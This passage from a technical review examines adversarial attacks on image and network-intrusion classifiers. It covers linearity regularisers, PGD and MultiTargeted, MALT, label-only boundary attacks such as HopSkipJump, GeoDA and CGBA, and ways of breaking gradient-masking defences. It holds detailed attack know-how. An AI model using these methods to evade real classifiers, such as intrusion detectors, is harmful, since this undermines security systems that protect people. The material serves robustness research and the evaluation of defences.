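| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Increasing the number of steps used in training from two to four reduced γ by a factor of about 100 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 46%. In the copies trained with one or two steps, the loss had become highly curved, which blocked weak attacks, but a strong attack still succeeded on every image. This failure is related to catastrophic overfitting.

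These results led Qin and colleagues to penalise non-linearity directly. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) makes training minimise

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

where δ is the change within the budget at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The penalties correspond to the two terms of the bound on how far an attack can raise the loss. With two search steps per training image and only the γ penalty switched on, the network had a robust accuracy of 44.50%. Ordinary adversarial training with two steps had produced 0%.

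Fewer steps also make training faster. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LLR needed 2 steps while adversarial training used 30, and LLR training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 47.0% with LLR and 39.7% with adversarial training. At 16/255, LLR no longer had an advantage, scoring 6.1% to adversarial training's 6.3%.

Qin and colleagues then compared several training methods under attacks of increasing strength. The table below covers four CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and the same smooth units. TRADES is a training method that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. The weak attack takes 20 steps, the strong attack searches more thoroughly for any wrong class, and the very strong attack searches for each wrong class separately. The last column is calculated from the others and gives the share of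 images broken by the very strong attack that the weak attack also breaks, assuming that the very strong attack breaks every image the weak one does.

| Training method | Unaltered | Weak | Strong | Very strong | Share found by weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% | 78% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% | 92% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% | 94% |
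| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% | 91% |

Adversarial training looks more robust than LLR under the weak attack, but LLR is more robust under the very strong one. Qin and colleagues attribute LLR's smaller decline (3.11 points, compared with 7.97 for adversarial training) to its more linear loss. They reason that if the loss were completely linear, one PGD step would find the best attack, so a stronger attack would do no better.

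This comparison comes closer than the others to holding distance fixed. The very strong attack broke 36% to 39% of test images on each of the four networks, so the networks had similar numbers of images with a known adversarial example within the budget. Among those images, the weak attack found fewer adversarial examples on the adversarially trained network than on the two networks with a curvature or linearity penalty, as one would expect if linearity made the search easier. However, the comparison does not match distances image by image, so the adversarial examples on one network could lie closer to the edge of the budget than those on another.

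Other details weaken the case for linearity as the explanation. The weak attack did best against TRADES, which has no linearity penalty. Qin and colleagues also found that LLR with two search steps produced similar values of γ to adversarial training with 20 steps, so a difference in γ may not account for the gap. Of the 7.97 points that the adversarially trained network lost, 5.17 came only when the attack searched for each wrong class separately. The weaker attacks may have followed their gradients well, but towards a poorly chosen class.

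A cleaner experiment would take networks with different values of γ, match images across networks by the distance to their closest known adversarial example, and count the steps the same attack needs on each. None of the experiments on trained networks described here does this.

A low γ for the loss also doesn't guarantee that every attack will work well. DeepFool left the LLR network with 65.87% accuracy, higher than for any of the other three methods, although stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of LLR networks to between 51% and 53%.

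The accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, ranked Qin and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 model 69th. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, almost identical to the 52.81% they had measured. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reached 73.71% after training with 300 million extra synthetic images. MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%. The leaderboard has also stagnated. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in this category, none newer than 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%.

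### PGD can fail on a linear network

With more than two classes, PGD can fail even on a network with exactly linear logits, because the decision function compares the correct class with the highest wrong class. Each comparison is linear, but the decision function has a corner wherever the highest wrong class changes.

For example, suppose the attacker can change a single input value by δ, between −1 and 1. The correct class leads class A by 1.2 − δ and class B by 1.5 + 2δ. At the original input, class A is the runner-up, so following the gradient raises δ. The attack reaches its limit at δ = 1, where the correct class still leads class A by 0.2. Lowering δ to −1 would have put class B ahead by 0.5. From any starting point above −0.1 (55% of the range), PGD moves in the wrong direction, however many steps it takes. Two random starts give it about a 70% chance of success.

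In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) measured how often PGD finds adversarial examples for linear classifiers. They generated a million random classifiers and kept the cases in which an adversarial example existed within the budget. With three classes and two random starts, PGD succeeded in 96.16% of these cases, and in 92.39% of those where only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Neither curvature in the logits nor distance to the decision boundary can explain the failures, since the classifiers were linear and every input was attackable.

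Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class, maximizing the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's logit. On a linear classifier, each of these differences is linear, so no search can get stuck at a corner. Gowal and colleagues prove that for a classifier with C classes, C − 1 searches always find an optimal attack if the logits are exactly linear throughout the budget and the set of allowed changes is convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the usual budgets do.

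By the theorem, linearity makes each search easy, but the attacker still has to choose the right class or try them all. Trying them all takes 9 searches on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

Trained networks are not exactly linear, but MultiTargeted still helped on those that were nearly linear. On a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, PGD with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each reduced accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05% with the same amount of computation. On a network trained with TRADES, accuracy was 53.70% under PGD and 53.07% under MultiTargeted. Extra restarts barely helped PGD on the CIFAR-10 networks, and Gowal and colleagues infer that on some images almost every random start leads PGD to the wrong class.

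Gowal and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits also give some evidence about curvature. They compared three adversarially trained MNIST networks, judging linearity by how closely gradients agreed at 100 random points around each of ten test images. On the smallest and most linear network, MultiTargeted beat PGD by 0.57 percentage points with equal computation. On the two larger networks, it did worse than PGD by 0.40 and 0.98 points, and it needed nine times as many restarts to roughly match PGD. The researchers conclude that less linear networks need more restarts. However, the smallest network was also much less robust, with about 74% accuracy under attack compared with 88% and 92% for the others, so distance to the decision boundary changed along with linearity.

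### Using near-linearity to choose a target

Attacking every wrong class takes a lot of compute when there are many, so AutoAttack aims its targeted attacks only at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The class with the second-highest logit need not have the nearest boundary, because the gap to another class may close faster, as in the linear example with two rival classes. Melamed and colleagues use this fact to choose better targets.

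The MALT attack starts with the 100 wrong classes that have the highest logits. For each class, it divides the gap between the correct class's logit and that class's logit by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. The result estimates the Euclidean distance to that class's boundary, and is exact if the classifier is linear. MALT then targets the nine classes with the shortest estimated distances, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

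Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine robust networks, five for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and usually a few more, so measured robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower. RobustBench now lists MALT as the best known attack on its leading CIFAR-100 model, with a robust accuracy of 42.66% instead of AutoAttack's 42.67%. On average, MALT was five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack saves time because it breaks more images early.

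MALT is faster than AutoAttack because it runs fewer attacks, not because each search takes fewer steps. In the worst case, MALT uses 1,900 forward and backward passes through the network and AutoAttack uses 9,727. Both spend 1,800 of these on APGD searches for nine target classes. MALT adds 100 passes to choose its targets and leaves out AutoAttack's other three attacks, including one that uses no gradients and takes 5,000 passes. MALT doesn't need those attacks because its linear estimate picks better target classes for APGD. If a network's gradients are misleading, the estimate could be wrong, and MALT would lack the gradient-free attack that might have revealed the problem.

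Melamed and colleagues also tested whether the gradient stays nearly constant within the budget, as their method assumes. It changed very little along random directions and noticeably more along adversarial ones. The change was about the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many input values. The researchers proved that simple two-layer networks are nearly linear in some directions after training, if the training data lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace and the network's units are smooth.

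For one of the two photographs, the logits along the path to the adversarial example looked less linear than usual. The researchers conjecture that this is because adversarial examples for that image are hard to find. The experiments show that a linear estimate is useful on networks that are already robust and fairly linear, but they do not compare more linear networks with less linear ones.

### Shallow networks for intrusion detection

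*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) appears to show the opposite, because simple networks were harder to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of network intrusion detection systems, which classify internet traffic as harmless or malicious. The networks had one to five hidden layers, between 12 and 123 input features, and either ReLU units or one of two smoother alternatives, tanh and ELU. They attacked each configuration with FGSM, PGD and a similar multi-step method.

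Attacks succeeded more often on deeper networks and, above 30 features, on networks with more features. They succeeded least often on networks with ReLU units. The best combination was a single hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU. At the largest budget (0.5, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1), attacks fooled this network less than 30% of the time. They fooled deeper ReLU networks more than half the time, even after adversarial training. elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that choosing the architecture carefully can replace an explicit defence.

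Gradient masking could explain at least part of this result, and elShehaby and Matrawy use it to explain the advantage of ReLU. They argue that switched-off ReLU units have zero slope, which makes it harder for an attack to find a way across the boundary. If so, the adversarial examples may still be there, and the low success rate measures how hard they are to find with gradients.

The study's results cannot be used to distinguish gradient masking from robustness, because every attack followed the gradients of the network under attack, with no gradient-free or transfer attacks for comparison. The multi-step attacks generally did better than FGSM, so the gradients were of some use, but they could still have been partly masked. The considerable drop in the shallow network's confidence is weak evidence that its gradients worked, because the confidence results may be unreliable. The deepest networks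 lost little confidence even though attacks often changed their predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the study's definition of confidence as the probability of the correct class.

Using fewer features could make a network more robust without gradient masking. If the attacker's effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued, cutting 123 features to 30 would halve it. The comparison with adversarial training mixes the effect of using fewer features with the other effects, because the adversarially trained networks used all the features and the shallow network used 30.

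The study also does not show how linearity affects an attack. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that deeper networks have more convoluted decision boundaries that give attackers more routes, but they did not measure curvature or distance to the boundary. Testing the shallow networks with a gradient-free attack, and with adversarial examples transferred from the tanh networks, would show how much of their apparent robustness remains.

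## Do boundary-walking attacks converge faster on flatter boundaries?

Several boundary-walking attacks treat the boundary as nearly flat, and they need fewer steps when it is. How long they take also depends heavily on the number of input values, even when the boundary is flat. The linearity of the score does not affect boundary-walking attacks, because they use only the predicted label. Cubing the score in the earlier worked example slowed DeepFool, but it leaves every label the same and so would not change how these attacks behave.

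### A random walk

Brendel and colleagues designed the first label-only attack that worked on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack. It starts from random noise in an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, or from a real image of the wrong class the attacker wants in a targeted one. At each step, the attack first moves sideways in a random direction, staying the same distance from the original image, and checks the label. If the image is still adversarial, the attack moves slightly towards the original and checks again.

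The attack also uses its sideways moves to test how flat the boundary is. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a move, about half of the random moves should leave the image adversarial. The attack shortens its moves when far fewer than half do, and lengthens them when half or more do. It therefore makes shorter moves where the boundary is curved.

A boundary-walking attack would be slow even on a perfectly flat boundary, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the useful one. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a random step typically covers only 1/388 of its length in any given direction. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million forward passes per image until it converged, while DeepFool needed only 7 forward and 37 backward passes to find adversarial examples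 at a similar distance. The median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool.

### Estimating the normal from labels

The Boundary Attack learns little from the moves it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every label to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. At a point x on the boundary, their attack tries B small random changes of length δ and computes

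v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

where the sum runs over B random directions u, each of length 1, and φ is 1 if the changed input is adversarial and −1 if it is not. Directions that lead into the adversarial region count as they are, and the others count in reverse. The components along the boundary mostly cancel, while those along the normal add up. In practice, HopSkipJump first subtracts the average of φ, which makes the estimate less noisy when x is not exactly on the boundary.

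Curvature biases this estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8g²)

where d is the number of input values, g is the length of the decision function's gradient at x, and L is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. If the decision function is linear, L is zero and the average estimate points in exactly the right direction. If it is curved, the attacker can compensate by making δ smaller, and HopSkipJump sets δ in proportion to 1/d. There is a limit to this, because a binary search only brings x close to the boundary, and if δ is too small, every change lands on the same side.

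Even on a flat boundary, random scatter causes error in the estimate of the normal. The tangent of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is about √(πd/2B), where B is the number of queries and d is the number of dimensions searched, by default one per input value. Getting within 10° therefore takes about 50 queries per input value, or 155,000 for a CIFAR-10 image and 7.6 million for an ImageNet image. With 1,000 queries, the estimate for a CIFAR-10 image is about 66° off. Many attacks reduce d by estimating the normal only among smooth, low-frequency patterns.

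After estimating the normal, HopSkipJump takes a step along it into the adversarial region. It then returns to the boundary by binary search along the line to the original image. Chen and colleagues prove that this process converges if there are two classes and the decision function is twice differentiable, with a gradient that changes at a bounded rate and stays above some minimum length on the boundary. They also assume that the attacker knows the exact gradient. If the step at iteration t is the current distance multiplied by t^(−q), with q between 1/2 and 1, then

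1 − cos θ ≤ c · t^(q−1)

where θ is the angle between the normal and the line from the original image to the current point. When θ is zero, the attack has reached a point where it stops improving, although a closer adversarial example may exist elsewhere. With q just above 1/2, the left-hand side shrinks roughly as 1/√t. Curvature enters the proof through the constants and not through the power of t, so the theorem does not promise a faster rate on a flatter boundary.

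### Treating the boundary as a plane

Two other attacks use flatness more directly. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, introduced qFool, which works in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the original image until the label changes, then use binary search to find a point on the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal at that point from labels, much as HopSkipJump does.
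3. Go back to the original image and search along the estimated normal until the label changes.

The third step relies on flatness. If the boundary is a plane, its normal is the same everywhere, so an estimate of the normal at any boundary point also gives the direction from the original image to the nearest boundary point. Real boundaries are not planes, so qFool repeats the last two steps from each new boundary point. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) is based on the same idea, but it also handles other measures of distance and has a convergence theorem.

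For example, suppose the boundary is flat and the attacker has found a boundary point at a distance of 10 from the original image, in a direction 60° from the normal. The nearest boundary point is at a distance of 10 × cos 60° = 5. Searching from the original image along the exact normal finds it at once, and searching along an estimate that is 10° off finds a point at 5/cos 10°, or about 5.08. HopSkipJump is slower even with exact normals, because it starts each step from the boundary point instead of the original image. Its first three iterations reach distances of 5.77, 5.25 and 5.10.

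A poor estimate can leave the attacker with a more distant point than the one it already had. An error of 66°, for example, would give a distance of about 12.1. The first estimates still help, because random noise usually meets the boundary in a direction almost 90° from the normal. Later iterations need better estimates and therefore more queries. Rahmati and colleagues calculate that the number of queries should grow by a constant factor with each iteration, about 1.4 with their settings. qFool, which allocates its queries by trial, also used most of them in the last iteration.

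Liu and colleagues compared qFool with the Boundary Attack on three ImageNet networks. With about 10,000 queries each, qFool's mean squared change to the image was 7 to 40 times smaller than the Boundary Attack's.

### How curvature stalls the search

Now suppose that the adversarial region is a ball of radius R instead of everything beyond a plane. The attacker again starts from a boundary point at a distance of 10 from the original image, in a direction 60° from the normal, and knows the normal exactly. The normal at that point leads to the centre of the ball. A search from the original image in the normal's direction follows a parallel line, 10 × sin 60° = 8.66 away, which misses the ball if R is less than 8.66. With R = 8, for example, the search finds no adversarial example, although the nearest one is only 7.62 from the original image.

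Rahmati and colleagues prove that GeoDA with exact normals converges linearly if κr is less than 1, meaning that the excess distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ at each iteration. Here r is the distance to the nearest boundary point, and κ is the curvature, defined as 1/R, where R is now the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary.

The proof uses the angle, seen from the original image, between the current boundary point and the nearest one. Each iteration multiplies the sine of this angle by rₜ/R, where rₜ is the current distance. When the angle is small, the excess distance grows with its square, so λ should be about (r/R)². Rahmati and colleagues' formula gives a somewhat smaller value, but both values fall to zero as the boundary flattens, so on this analysis the attack converges faster on flatter boundaries.

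The ratio rₜ/R also explains the example. With R = 10, the ratio is 1, and the search returns to a distance of 10 every time. With R = 8, it is 1.25 and the search misses, even though κr = 7.62/8 = 0.95 satisfies the theorem's condition. The proof also requires the current distance to be less than R, so the attack can fail from a distant starting point.

GeoDA's experiments suggest that real boundaries are curved enough to affect the attack. On a flat boundary, the attack would do best to use all its queries for a single estimate of the normal. When Rahmati and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50, it did worse than either dividing the queries evenly across iterations or increasing them from one iteration to the next. They attribute the result to curvature, which only more iterations can overcome.

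### Searching along a semicircle

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) searches along a semicircle instead of a straight line. The semicircle's diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point, and its arc bulges towards the estimated normal. The attack uses a form of binary search to find where the arc crosses the boundary.

Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original image than the current boundary point is, so the search cannot increase the perturbation. Any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so if the boundary is flat, the point where the semicircle crosses it is the closest boundary point to the original image within the plane of the search. In the flat example, CGBA reaches a distance of exactly 5 even if the estimated normal is 10° off, as long as the error lies within that plane. In a high-dimensional space, most of the error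 lies outside the plane. With an error of 66°, CGBA would reach a distance of about 8.4, compared with 12.1 for the straight search.

When the boundary is strongly curved, the crossing can be far from the best point. Reza and colleagues designed a variant, CGBA-H, for this case. It tries the point on the semicircle at half the angle to the estimated normal, then a quarter, and so on until it finds an adversarial point. From there it searches straight towards the original image.

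The table shows how far each attack gets in one iteration with an exact normal, starting from the same point at a distance of 10.

| Radius of adversarial region | Nearest adversarial example | Straight search | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (flat) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.77 |
| 20 | 6.46 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 6.62 |
| 10 | 7.32 | 10.00 | 7.56 | 7.32 |
| 8 | 7.62 | misses | 7.92 | 7.65 |
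| 2 | 9.14 | misses | 9.61 | 9.45 |

CGBA is best on flat and gently curved boundaries, and CGBA-H is best on strongly curved ones. The smaller regions also have less room for improvement because their nearest point is farther away. But even as a share of the possible improvement, CGBA's gain falls from 100% on the flat boundary to 45% at a radius of 2.

### Queries and perturbation sizes

Reza and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 images or pairs of images per network. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a smaller, related network, PreActResNet-18, for CIFAR-10. The table gives the median Euclidean size of the perturbation after 1,000 and 20,000 queries, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SurFree is an earlier attack that also follows a semicircle but chooses its direction at random instead of estimating a normal.

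| Attack | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 → 1.79 | 64.27 → 7.99 | 0.531 → 0.140 | 1.771 → 0.252 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 → 2.20 | – | 2.410 → 1.116 | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 → 0.97 | – | 0.428 → 0.140 | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 → 0.59 | 78.99 → 5.38 | 0.409 → 0.135 | 2.012 → 0.247 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 → 0.62 | 56.01 → 4.03 | 0.435 → 0.140 | 1.257 → 0.251 |

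In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, CGBA reached a perturbation of 1.44 after 5,000 queries, smaller than HopSkipJump's after 20,000. GeoDA started well but fell behind HopSkipJump. Treating the boundary as a plane may give GeoDA quick early progress but leave it dependent on its latest estimate of the normal. On CIFAR-10, GeoDA's result after 20,000 queries was eight times worse than HopSkipJump's. Curvature could be responsible, but so could settings that suit larger images.

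Results for the same attack vary between papers. For untargeted HopSkipJump on a 50-layer ResNet with 20,000 queries, Chen and colleagues report a median perturbation of 0.84, Rahmati and colleagues 1.85, and Reza and colleagues 1.79. For GeoDA, the attack's own paper reports about 1.0, less than half of what Reza and colleagues measured for it. Comparisons within one table are safer. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks that work without access to the network's weights, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) warn that some comparisons between papers are invalid because the papers test under different conditions.

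Chen and colleagues' results show that an attack can converge quickly even when the boundary is distant. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries in untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump's median perturbation fell by only 11% on MNIST, from 1.67 to 1.48, but by 63% on ImageNet, from 2.30 to 0.84. The attack had therefore converged sooner on MNIST, although its final median perturbation was larger there. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the number of queries needed depends on the number of input values and on how smooth the boundary is. MNIST images have far fewer input values (784) than ImageNet images, so this comparison doesn't show whether a smoother boundary contributed to the faster convergence.

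### Targeted attacks meet more curved boundaries

Targeted attacks need many more queries than untargeted ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median perturbation after 20,000 queries was 10.95 with a target class and 0.84 without one.

Curvature is one reason that different attacks do better in untargeted and targeted settings. Reza and colleagues plotted slices of the boundary for five untargeted attacks and five targeted ones. The untargeted boundaries were close to straight, while the targeted ones were strongly curved and enclosed a narrow adversarial region. The sample is small, but the attacks' results fit this difference in curvature. CGBA did slightly better than CGBA-H in untargeted attacks on ImageNet with 20,000 queries, and CGBA-H did better in targeted ones.

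Liu and colleagues had already designed the targeted version of qFool for this difference. They argue that the boundary between an image and a distant target image cannot be treated as flat. The attack therefore moves a short way off the boundary along the estimated normal, searches from there towards the original image, and repeats, instead of searching from the original image along the normal. It was well ahead of the Boundary Attack for the first several thousand queries, but the Boundary Attack caught up at around 100,000.

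Even the targeted boundary becomes easier as the attack proceeds. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA had the largest perturbations after 1,000 queries, but by 10,000 its perturbations were smaller than HopSkipJump's. Reza and colleagues explain that the boundary looks flatter from the original image as the attack gets closer to that image. In the notation of GeoDA's proof, rₜ/R falls because rₜ falls, even if R stays the same.

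Targeted attacks are also slow for other reasons. The attacker has to reach one particular class, so the nearest acceptable point is usually farther away. Chen and colleagues add that an arbitrary starting image can trap the attack in a poor local minimum. Reza and colleagues found that choosing the best of 50 starting images cut the initial perturbation from about 85 to less than 55, using roughly 110 extra queries.

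### The same attack on flatter networks

Most of these results compare different attacks on the same network. They show that an attack can use fewer queries by assuming the boundary is flat, which is indirect evidence that a flatter network would be quicker to attack. A direct test requires running the same attack on networks whose boundaries differ in curvature.

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, comes closest. Sun's method runs CGBA and fits a circle to the boundary between successive points, using only labels. It reports the current distance divided by the circle's radius, which is the ratio rₜ/R that governs GeoDA's convergence. Sun gives the results as logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio for targeted attacks has the following ranges:

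| Networks | Distance from original image | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1 to 6 | 0.5 to 4.9 | 0.03 to 0.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30 to 80 | 26 to 31 | 1.2 to 11 |

At every distance, the robust networks had flatter boundaries than the standard ones. This agrees with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary. Among the robust networks, the more robust ones did not always have flatter boundaries, though Sun argues that curvature tracks how robust each network is. On ImageNet, for instance, the second most robust of the three robust networks had the most curved boundary at distances of 30 to 40.

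The absolute values may be misleading because the estimated normals are inaccurate, and a slanted slice through a curved surface looks more curved than a perpendicular one. The ImageNet distances are also far larger than the perturbations at the end of a successful attack, so they describe the attack's early stages.

CGBA seems to have converged more slowly on the robust networks, whose boundaries are flatter, so flatness alone probably doesn't determine speed. Sun ran it for 30 iterations on the robust CIFAR-10 networks and 20 on the standard one, and for 60 and 40 on ImageNet, citing a difference in convergence speed. The robust networks' boundaries are also farther from the images, which may explain why the perturbation took longer to shrink through a fixed range of distances. Sun measured curvature, not the number of queries needed to get close to the nearest adversarial example.

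HopSkipJump's results on MNIST also don't separate the distance to the boundary from the effort needed to find it. On an ordinary network, its median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 0.235, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. On an adversarially trained network, only 11.0% of its attacks succeeded with a perturbation of 0.3 or less, even after 50,000 queries. A multi-step gradient attack with full access to the network succeeded on 7.4% of images. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump was already comparable to the gradient attacks after 1,000 queries, so its low success rate on the adversarially trained network is probably due more to a distant boundary than to a difficult search.

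Reza and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 200 images for untargeted attacks. They found that CGBA did much better than earlier attacks and suggest that a flatter boundary helped it. This is plausible, but they compared attacks on this network and did not test whether CGBA needed fewer queries on it than on a standard network.

### Attacks since 2025

Newer attacks try to adapt to curvature or avoid estimating the normal. Sun's attack, CDBA, follows CGBA's semicircle, then checks whether a path that allows for curvature would get closer. If not, it skips the extra search to save queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) notes that the semicircle leads to the nearest boundary point only if the boundary is flat. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026)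 describes an attack that searches in a latent space, a compressed representation of images, and uses the boundary's curvature instead of assuming the boundary is flat.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) points out that attacks that estimate normals typically need many queries. Ray-search attacks avoid this problem by treating the distance to the boundary as a function of direction and searching for the direction that minimises it. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up this search with acceleration techniques from optimisation. This function is not linear even when the boundary is flat. In the flat example, the distance is 5 divided by the cosine of the angle from the normal, so it rises slowly at first and then without limit as the angle approaches 90°.

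*GuidedRay* (2026) addresses targeted attacks, where curvature causes the most difficulty. It uses only labels and example images of the target class, without a second network to provide directions.

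## How does gradient masking hide an easy attack?

Masked gradients do not lead an attack to the adversarial examples near an input. Boundary-walking attacks ignore gradients, so they can still find these examples. In the simplest cases, masking leaves the decision boundary unchanged, and a one-line change to a gradient-based attack makes the search easy again.

### From masked to obfuscated gradients

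*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. The classifier's output stays constant until a different training example becomes the most similar, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It can still misclassify slightly altered inputs, and attacks computed on a smoothed version of the classifier often work against it.

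*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) applies the term "gradient masking" more broadly, to training methods that penalise large gradients. A model would be robust if its gradient were small everywhere within the attacker's budget, but these methods penalise the gradient only at the training examples. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explain that this can cause sharp curvature close to those examples, which makes the linear approximation meaningless.

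For example, suppose a score stays at 1 while an input value changes by up to 0.1 in either direction, then falls by 5 per unit of further change, reaching zero at a total change of 0.3. A linear score that falls from 1 at a rate of 3.33 per unit reaches zero at the same distance. One FGSM step of size 0.3 brings the linear score to zero, but FGSM leaves the input to the first score unchanged because the gradient at the starting point is zero.

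Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the largest gradient anywhere within the budget. With a budget of 0.5, the flat-topped score can fall by at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, whereas the gradient at the starting point predicts no fall. For networks with one hidden layer, they compute an upper limit on this largest gradient and train the network to keep that limit low. For one of their MNIST networks, they prove that no attack with ε = 0.1 can raise the test error above 35%.

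Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, to separate them from networks that learn misleading gradients during training. They examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which were claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

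### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no usable derivative or because of numerical error. One such operation is thermometer encoding, which was designed to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The derivative is therefore zero between levels and undefined at the jumps.

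A CIFAR-10 network with this encoding was still 50% accurate under the designers' own attack at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% with an attack called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the unchanged network to get its output, but replaces the encoding with a ramp that rises steadily with the pixel value when it computes the gradient. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors do little harm over many steps. The attack was much less effective on this defence when it used the ramp to compute the output as well.

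Combining the encoding with adversarial training appeared to give 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had not made the network more robust, although it had made it less linear. Athalye and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to training against the weaker attack that the encoding's designers used.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs, so the gradient differs between runs. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues combined ten gradients at every step, fixed a numerical error caused by dividing by numbers close to zero, and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. The method works because the gradient of an average output equals the average of the gradients.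 Averaging over ten independent runs reduces the random error by a factor of about 3, but each step takes ten times as much computation.

When a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, the gradient is a product of many factors and can vanish or explode. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 2 to about 10³⁰. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Because the replacement image is close to the original, Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as if the two were identical, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

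None of these attacks needed a larger budget than the designers had allowed. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

### How a confident network loses its gradient

Numerical error can mask gradients even in a linear classifier. To see when this begins, suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by a logit margin of m = 10. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −p∇m, where p = 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the probability of the wrong class. Multiplying both logits by a constant c changes the margin to cm and the gradient to −c∇m/(1 + eᶜᵐ).

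| Multiplier c | Margin | Probability of the wrong class | Effect in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
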